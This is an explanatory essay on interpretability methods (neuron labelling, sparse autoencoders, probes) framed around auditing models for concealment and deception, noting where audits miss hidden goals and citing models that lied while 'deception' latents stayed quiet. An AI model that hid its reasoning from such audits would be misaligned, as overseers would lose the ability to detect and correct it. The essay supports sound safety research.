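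Researchers also have to decide what kind of cut-off to use, such as a percentile (for example, the top 1% of activations) or a fraction of the neuron's maximum. For a neuron that responds to one word in ten thousand, the top 1% would consist almost entirely of words it barely responds to, and the neuron would seem to respond to a mix of unrelated things. A cut-off at half its maximum would exclude those words. For a neuron that responds strongly to a tenth of all words, the top 1% would show only a small part of what it responds to, and the neuron might look more selective than it is.

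Cammarata opposes holding every neuron to one standard and would judge each by its natural range. That seems right for understanding a particular neuron. It works less well for producing a percentage, because the researcher can choose a new cut-off for each neuron, and one who expects neurons to be clean may choose cut-offs at which they look clean. A cut-off fixed beforehand would misdescribe some neurons, but nobody could adjust it to suit the hypothesis. Cammarata reports that about 97% of the neurons in a few small samples are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations count. By Cammarata's account, lower cut-offs mostly add related things and seldom make a neuron uninterpretable.

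### What counts as one thing?

Even after the cut-off is set, someone has to decide which activations belong together. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one concept or two. An automated tool classified the *Titanic* neuron as responding to unrelated things. Many of these seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the tool did not detect because it used only the preceding text.

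The problem is sharper for a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". During training it came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, since the letters and the phrase have nothing obvious in common. Cammarata, who knows how it developed, counts it as one thing with offshoots and calls the pattern recursive generalization.

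Whether this is one concept or two is a matter of convention, but how the neuron developed is a matter of fact. Anyone who saves copies of a model during training can look for the intermediate stages, and if they are usually missing, Cammarata's explanation is wrong however people count the concepts. Cammarata thinks the count matters much less than why several things share a neuron, and this seems to be the better question. If a neuron's functions developed from one another, a researcher who knows one of them knows roughly where to look for the others, which would not be the case if the network had grouped them arbitrarily.

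This only partly helps an auditor. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on concealment. If features were packed into neurons arbitrarily, it might also fire on cookery, and an auditor would easily see that a recipe was unrelated. If the neuron's other features are offshoots of concealment, they might include privacy, tact and surprise parties, which an auditor could easily mistake for concealment.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

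In the technical paper that accompanied Cammarata's essay in November 2026, Tigges and colleagues accept that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what someone takes to be a single concept. To avoid relying on how similar a neuron's examples look to a person, they group its activations by computational function. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and call each group a mode. Two passages on different subjects can belong to one mode if the network handles them the same way.

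They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at every step. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This bears on the cut-off problem, because the small rise in loss is a reason to set weak activations aside that doesn't depend on how tidy the strong ones look.

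The 2.9% rise is small, but it is an average over a large body of text and could hide a big effect on a rare kind of text, such as text that involves deceiving an overseer.

Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also ran baselines with random directions, the control that a claim about bases needs. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if the same procedure sorted random directions just as neatly, the neatness would come from the procedure and would be no reason to prefer neurons.

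AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given only the description distinguished passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. But a description can do well on this test even if it is too broad. "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text very well, even if the neuron fired only for Colorado. A judge with 95% accuracy can also produce mostly false positives when a neuron fires rarely. If the judge were equally likely to misclassify both kinds of passage and the neuron fired in one passage out of a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it rightly flagged.

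In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model worse, and then substituted activations that a simulator had guessed from the description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. In a third test, a model used the description to write new text, and the neurons fired more strongly on it than on anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. These tests are more convincing than a person's sense that twenty examples look alike, because a vague or wrong description would probably fail them. Tigges and colleagues had also listed beforehand the ways neurons could prove intractable: they might lack identifiable roles, respond to things that no short description covers, or be hard to describe precisely enough to predict.

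### Reading neurons by what they add

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, counted in yet another way, looking at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. They read the contributions with a version of the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

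A researcher who sorts neurons by input would assign the "John" neuron two unrelated functions, one for password cracking and one for the Gospels, while a researcher who sorts by output would assign it only one. The gate is open only when the neuron's activation is negative, so the neuron adds the reverse of its fixed vector. Someone who read that vector without checking the activation's sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

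Neurons look very clean when sorted by output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't conflict with Cammarata's finding that 7% of poles have two jobs, which counts poles rather than sampled cases and concerns input rather than output. The John neuron would pass Shone and Dunlap's test but could fail one based on input.

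They also re-examined the two other observations that had turned the field away from neurons. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. The older observation about facts was correct, since they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

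Neurons are also useful in practice. In their companion piece, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do and help auditors find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons generally beat keyword search at spotting harmful text, but they usually do less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### A smaller share of a larger number

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model, and measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, which means that every token passes through the same MLPs, and six were mixtures of experts. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four dense families the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma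 3, for example, it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number kept still rose.

| Dense family | Sizes compared | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

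Both trends are real, and they don't conflict. The dispute is over which one "clean" should refer to, and that depends on the task. Neither number is needed to judge whether a particular neuron can bear a label, but the second is needed to account for everything a model did at one token. Reading 286,000 neurons at one second each would take about 79 hours. The test may also partly explain the rising number, because 2.9% is a smaller absolute amount when the loss is lower. It is 0.087 for a loss of 3.0 and 0.058 for a loss of 2.0. Larger models usually have lower losses, so they face a stricter limit.

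For the same model and the same 2.9%, the share of neurons kept depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts the router had picked, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai calculated, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the neurons compete in a single ranking, staying within the limit requires keeping 12%.

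Another of inneratom-ai's findings, which could matter more, is that expert neurons look unusually selective only when researchers measure them on the tokens that the router sends them. Selective here means that a neuron's strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups made by k-means, a standard way to group similar items, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting, since a neuron that sees only tokens of one kind can hardly respond to many kinds. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect there may be smaller. A further study is planned to test the 90% itself.

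### The text a neuron is tested on

Each of these percentages also depends on the text used to measure it. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers want interpretability mainly for cases in which a model does something new or unexpected, and that a method which explains familiar text may not help there. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, such as a randomly generated puzzle. It also suggests that an explanation of a model's internals should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

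This objection is empirical, and it has a precedent in 2021 work, cited by Shone and Dunlap, which found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. A neuron that fires only on the *Titanic* in encyclopedia articles may do something else in a jailbreak, and no amount of encyclopedia text would reveal it. The experiment in which a model wrote text to excite a neuron goes a little beyond the corpus, but it started from a description based on that corpus, so it would tend to find more of what the researchers already knew about. testingthewaters hasn't shown that neurons become illegible on unusual text. Until someone tests this, the 90% is best read as a figure for ordinary text, while auditors looking for hidden goals are interested in unusual text.

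### Naming parts and understanding the whole

Some critics doubt the choice of basis matters as much as either side thinks. Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but didn't significantly change the overall picture.

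Potts was speaking in October, before Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap had published their measurements. "Hunch" fits the neuron evidence less well now, although Cammarata's own label for the essay was "working hypothesis". Commercial interest is another reason for care. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This makes outside checks such as inneratom-ai's more valuable, but it doesn't make the results wrong, and the teams at Transluce and Anthropic reached related ones without working for Goodfire.

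Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model's workings anyone understands, and Cammarata's 90% refers to how many poles have one main job, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Someone could know the main job of nearly every pole and still have very little idea how the model works. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has itself moved away from breaking whole models into components and towards work that may help with safety sooner.

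The two numbers do reflect a factual disagreement about how much combinations of neurons matter, which Cammarata agrees is an open question. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the text is about the model itself, and another outputs 1 when something is hidden. A later layer responds only when their sum exceeds 1.5, so both neurons must be active. Each neuron responds to one thing and could be labeled accurately. But the later layer responds to the direction along (1, 1), which stands for something like "I am hiding something", and an auditor who checked the neurons one at a time would not find that among their labels.

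## Dictionary size, sparsity and random seed in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn directions that combine several neurons, so it could in principle learn a separate latent for "I am hiding something". Whether it does depends on the random seed and on settings the researcher picks before training, such as the size of the dictionary and how many latents may be active at once.

### The objective

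Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the SAE as two steps. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of latent values f, and a decoder turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are matrices of learned weights and the b's are learned offsets. The function σ (ReLU, for example) removes negative values, which leaves many latents at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make this loss small on average:

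loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. In the standard version, S(f) is the sum of the latent values, known as the L1 penalty. Suppose x is (1, 0.5), the SAE reconstructs it as (0.9, 0.5), and two latents are active at 0.6 and 0.8. With λ at 0.1, the error is 0.01, the penalty is 0.14 and the loss is 0.15. Researchers also hold the length of every decoder direction at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the latent values and stretching the directions.

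Each part of the autoencoder builds in an assumption about the model. The decoder can only add directions together, so using it assumes that features combine by addition. Latent values can't be negative, so each feature can only push in one direction. The reconstruction error measures mistakes by their size, which makes sense if the large parts of an activation are the important ones. Using the sparsity penalty assumes that few features are present at a time, and that the best description of an activation is the one with the lowest penalty. TopK SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit, k, on the number of active latents.

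### Animals and dogs

Suppose a model represents "animal" along a = (1, 0) and "dog" along d = (0, 1). A cat produces the activation a, and a dog produces a + d = (1, 1). An SAE with the dictionary {a, d} represents a dog with two latents, each at 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with the dictionary {a, (a + d)/1.41} uses only the second latent, at 1.41. (Dividing by 1.41 gives the direction a length of 1.) For a cat, the total is 1 with either dictionary, and both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. With λ at 0.1, the second dictionary reduces the loss on a dog from 0.2 to 0.141.

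The encoder can produce this result because its "animal" latent can compute the first coordinate minus the second, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that does not activate on dogs, although by assumption the model represents every dog as an animal.

Researchers call this absorption. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same calculation and credits it to Chanin and colleagues. Absorption leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the reconstruction score can't reveal it. In real SAEs, a latent for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because "short" has its own latent. The survey reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with dictionary size and sparsity. These rates are based on comparisons between latents and probe directions, so they depend on any assumptions built into the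 probes.

Absorption is closely related to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents replaced it: one for the letters in base64 text, one for the digits, and one for passages that encode plain text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". In the example, the "animal" latent now means "animals other than dogs".

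Absorption could easily mislead an auditor. If a dictionary has separate latents for hiding a mistake and for deleting a log, its general "concealment" latent may not fire in exactly those cases. Absorption is one possible reason why "deception" latents seldom fired during the lies in *The Secret Agenda*, though the labels may have been wrong instead.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

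Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would list a model's real features. To make this hope testable, Leask and colleagues defined a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2 Small.

Their first method, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice, so they replace the old latents with the new ones. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular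 ones. They counted a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was at most 0.7.

The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that the SAE with 768 lacked. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. At each further increase in size, up to 12,288 latents, the larger SAE again had novel latents. The absence of a concealment latent in one dictionary is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not represent concealment.

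To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to represent each of 49,152 directions. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model that saw only the descriptions of the meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size.

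The sparsity penalty explains why a large SAE would build such combinations. Six latents are enough to describe shapes in three colours and three forms, with two active per picture. With nine combined latents, such as "blue square", only one is active per picture. An SAE with room for nine can lower its penalty by learning them, even if the model itself uses six separate features.

The evidence that latents aren't atomic is weaker than the evidence that dictionaries are incomplete. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the latents' directions. Like any SAE, it is also trained to produce sparse sums, so it would tend to break Einstein into a few parts even if the model represented Einstein as a single unit.

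### Changing only the seed

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights, and the choice of seed is arbitrary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used different seeds to train two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. They paired the latents one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

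With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to describe. One fired on "the" and similar words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting when it would fire. The latent assigned as its match in the second SAE had a vague description about punctuation. A description can therefore predict a latent's behaviour well even when another run would not have produced that latent.

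Leask and colleagues report much more overlap, with 94% of latents in their GPT-2 SAEs having a counterpart in another SAE of the same size. They used an L1 penalty and compared only decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and more in small dictionaries than in large ones, so the two results are probably compatible.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent of one SAE had a match in the others. They also compared several types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents:

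| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE reconstructs activations least well, so choosing an SAE by its reconstruction score may give a researcher a less repeatable dictionary. Longer training reduced the share of TopK latents that almost never recur, but this share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

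Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often. They also tended to respond to surface details, with 39% of their descriptions mentioning a fragment of a word, compared with 11% for stable latents.

Although the individual unstable latents changed direction from run to run, together they covered nearly the same region of activation space, so they aren't pure noise. The three directions used earlier to illustrate superposition, 120 degrees apart in a plane, show how this can happen. If another run learned the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees within the plane, each new direction would have a similarity of at most 0.5 with any old one. None would count as a match, but both sets would span the same plane.

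The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstructions at both sizes were already close to the reference's, so an SAE can reproduce activations accurately long before its individual latents settle.

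A stability figure depends on how researchers measure it. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the archetypal SAE, a design that had seemed unusually stable, starts with the same dictionary directions in every run, while the ordinary SAEs in the comparison started with different ones. Cosine similarity can also mislead when directions lie close to the average of the data. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted.

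### What each architecture can pick out

More data and more seeds won't help if the architecture can't represent the concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which arrangements of concepts each type of SAE can separate. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie along a single direction at distances 1, 2 and 3, a latent that fires on the middle one must also fire on one of its neighbours. A TopK SAE separates concepts by angle, and its fixed k builds in the assumption that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions.

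The researchers tested this on artificial clusters of points, where they knew the right answer. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms, on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never scored above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. In another test, on five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The researchers then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures distances to learned landmarks, and it reached a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster in the first test.

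SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts lie some distance apart. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a similar contrast between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. If a model stores the days of the week on a circle, a method that uses points could place them around the circle and keep Sunday next to Monday. The correct concepts were known for the artificial clusters, but nobody knows them for a real model. Hindupur and colleagues also tested a small language model and an image model, but they had to use familiar categories, such as parts of speech, as the concepts to find.

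### Deriving the oddities from the loss

Dorrell's theory, from June 2026, derives both splitting and absorption from the L1 version of the loss, with no assumption about how the model produces its activations. It implies that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is active. A "labrador" latent next to a "dog" latent would break this rule, since every labrador is a dog. The SAE can satisfy the rule by splitting "dog" into breeds or by keeping "dog" inactive on labradors. A researcher who finds no broad latent above the narrow ones therefore can't conclude that the model lacks a hierarchy of concepts, because the SAE wouldn't show the hierarchy even if there were one.

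The theory also implies that latents would keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Whenever two latents with different directions combine to reconstruct an activation, a single latent in the direction of that activation would incur a smaller sparsity penalty. For two perpendicular unit-length latents, each active at strength 1, the penalty would fall from 2 to 1.41. With unlimited room, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every direction that occurs in the data, and increasing its size would never reveal the model's own list of features.

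Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE for GPT-2. Among about 3,700 active latents, no pair broke it on the kind of web text the SAE was trained on, but some pairs did on French, German and computer code. A latent for French loan words, which rarely fires on English, fired widely on French text and so overlapped with everything else. Auditors could use the check as an easy warning, since the transcripts that worry them may differ greatly from an SAE's training text. However, a dictionary can pass and still be far from optimal. The theory also assumes an idealised encoder that always finds the best latent values.

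### A case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that researchers had given up on real units too early. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a long fixed list. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer latents per input, and any shorter dictionary needs at least twice as many for some inputs. They also show that an SAE too small for the whole list should still find the most common atoms. A larger one should keep those and add rarer ones.

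If this is right, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one, SAEs trained on different texts should overlap, and broad latents that vanish through splitting should come back at larger sizes. Peng and colleagues tested all three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The typical overlap was 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

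The third prediction concerns splitting directly. For texts that start with certain letters, the researchers measured how often the best latent for "starts with a" fired:

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the general latent had mostly stopped firing on them. At the largest dictionary size, the general latent fired on all three again, alongside the specific latents.

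The smaller SAEs also had a stricter limit on active latents, and the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave them the same limit as the largest. The dog example shows why the limit matters. If only one latent may be active, {a, (a + d)/1.41} can describe a dog but {a, d} can't. If two may be active, both dictionaries do equally well, so there is no pressure towards absorption. This also largely reconciles the result with Dorrell's, because under an L1 penalty every unit of activation adds to the loss whatever the dictionary size, while a TopK SAE incurs no extra loss as long as it stays within its limit.

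The results challenge the view that latents just keep splitting, but they come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. All the SAEs in the study are also designed to find sparse sums of directions, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the model is built from such sums.

### Maps at different scales

There is a good defence of SAEs that doesn't assume features are atoms. A road atlas that shows Lyon as a dot and a street plan that shows it as several hundred streets are both accurate, and neither has to identify the city's real parts. In the same way, a model could represent base64 text and also the letters and digits within it, and SAEs of two sizes would each capture part of this correctly. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several sizes and using the one that suits the task. *Feature Superposition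 in Neural Networks* also notes that a dictionary can differ from the features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly.

This defence holds only if the dictionaries agree where they overlap, as maps of the same place must. The three narrow base64 latents should together fire on nearly the same text as the broad one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting this way, and researchers can check for it. Absorption meets the condition only if someone corrects the absorbed latent's label from "animal" to "animals other than dogs", because the latent doesn't fire on dogs.

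Differences between seeds are harder to defend like this, since two SAEs of the same size are maps at the same scale. Sometimes both maps may be accurate but leave out different villages, which would fit the orphans that Paulo and Belrose could describe well. Where two runs find the same plane but different directions within it, the directions are more like the lines of two grids drawn over the same land. They have meaning only within the run that produced them, although the plane itself does not depend on the run.

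Some of an auditor's claims therefore hold up better than others when the dictionary size or random seed changes. The claim that certain activations carry information about concealment can hold up, because another dictionary can carry the same information in different latents. Claims about a common, clearly described latent often hold up too. Claims about how many deception features a model has don't, because the number depends on the size of the dictionary. An inactive latent, or the lack of a latent with the right name, also doesn't show that a model isn't concealing anything.

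The auditor's "concealment" latent could be stable or unstable across seeds. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, rare and context-specific latents vary most between seeds, and hiding things from overseers is rare in ordinary text. But the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, whereas concealment is a matter of meaning. The auditor can settle this by training, say, twenty SAEs with different seeds. A latent that turns up in nineteen of them is not an accident of the SAE's random starting values (in a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were that stable). It could still be an effect of the loss, which all twenty runs share. If the loss favours a "concealment" latent that doesn't activate on the most specific kinds of concealment, that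 gap will also recur across seeds.

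## The choice of probe

An auditor who already has a concept in mind could train a probe for it instead of using a dictionary. This avoids assuming that features are sparse, but the result depends on which family of classifiers and which labelled examples the auditor chooses.

### What a probe's score means

Each activation has a label y (say, 1 for concealment and 0 for none). Training selects the function in the probe class V that has the smallest average loss on part of the data, and the score is that function's accuracy on the held-out data.

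A linear probe outputs 1 when w·h + c > 0, where h is the activation, w·h is the reading along the direction w, and c is an offset. Training can adjust only w and c, so the boundary is always flat. A small MLP can fit bent or curved boundaries as well as flat ones.

Researchers often summarise a high probe score by saying that the model encodes X. The full claim is that some function in the probe class V can recover X from the activations at this layer and these tokens, on data like these. The claim may be false for another probe class or dataset, even though the network is the same.

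### Exclusive-or

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and the property of interest is exclusive-or (XOR), meaning that exactly one of them is 1.

| Activation (a, b) | XOR | Linear probe: 1 if a + b > 0.5 | Nonlinear probe: ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

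The linear probe gets three of the four cases right, and no other linear probe does better. To get the first three right, its weights w₁ and w₂ and its offset c must satisfy c ≤ 0, w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0. Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c ≤ 0, it follows that w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, so the probe wrongly outputs 1 for (1, 1).

Suppose an activation's two coordinates hold the bits a and b. It is unclear whether the activation encodes their XOR. The coordinates fully determine the XOR, but a linear probe cannot compute it, so a researcher who tries only linear probes could miss information that the network's later, nonlinear layers might use. A nonlinear probe can compute the XOR, but the activation contains only a and b, so a researcher who credits the network with XOR may be describing a calculation that only the probe performed.

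### A board that linear probes missed

The first of these errors occurred in experiments on Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and two-layer MLPs did much better. MLPs had almost none of this advantage on a network with random weights, which suggested that the trained network had learned the board and stored it nonlinearly.

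In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and linear probes then worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes scored about 75% at every layer with black and white labels. With the new labels, they scored 90.8% at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

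A disc's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player to move and whose turn it is. That player's discs are black on black's turn and white on white's turn. As the table shows, the linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, which is how people naturally describe an Othello board but not how the network represents it.

### When the probe does the work

The opposite error worried Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They pointed out that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their remedy was to give the same probe a second task that has nothing to do with what the network learned. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 possible tags at random. "Dog" might get tag 12 in every sentence.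 Grammar is no help with this, so the probe has to memorise. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity, and measured it on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

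Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is too unlike language. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt. The linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2% on the first layer and 65.2% on the second, so control accuracy depends partly on how easily the probe can identify the word from each layer.

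Control tasks have nevertheless remained a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents them as the baseline for probes. They do catch mistakes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), six MLP probes scored 82% or more, which seemed to show that models represented the colours of objects, but the control probes matched or beat all six. Control tasks are less useful for following a model through training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that control scores barely changed as models learned, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was nearly the raw score curve shifted up or down.

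### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the probe class part of the definition of information. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the messages contain as much about the opponent's plans as the decrypted text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. For anyone else they are nearly worthless. Xu and colleagues define the uncertainty about a label Y that remains after a predictor from class V has seen X, and then the information that X provides:

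H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f\[x\](y) that any f in V can achieve

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f\[x\](y) is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label. If the four XOR cases are equally common, a predictor without access to the activation can do no better than assign 50% to each label, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If V contains every possible function, access to the activation removes all of that uncertainty, so the usable information is 1 bit, the same as Shannon's. If V contains only linear probes that output probabilities, the best of them still assigns 50% to each label in every case, so the usable information is 0 bits. A linear probe can get three cases right, but it loses at least as much on the fourth as it gains by assigning higher probabilities to the correct labels in those three.

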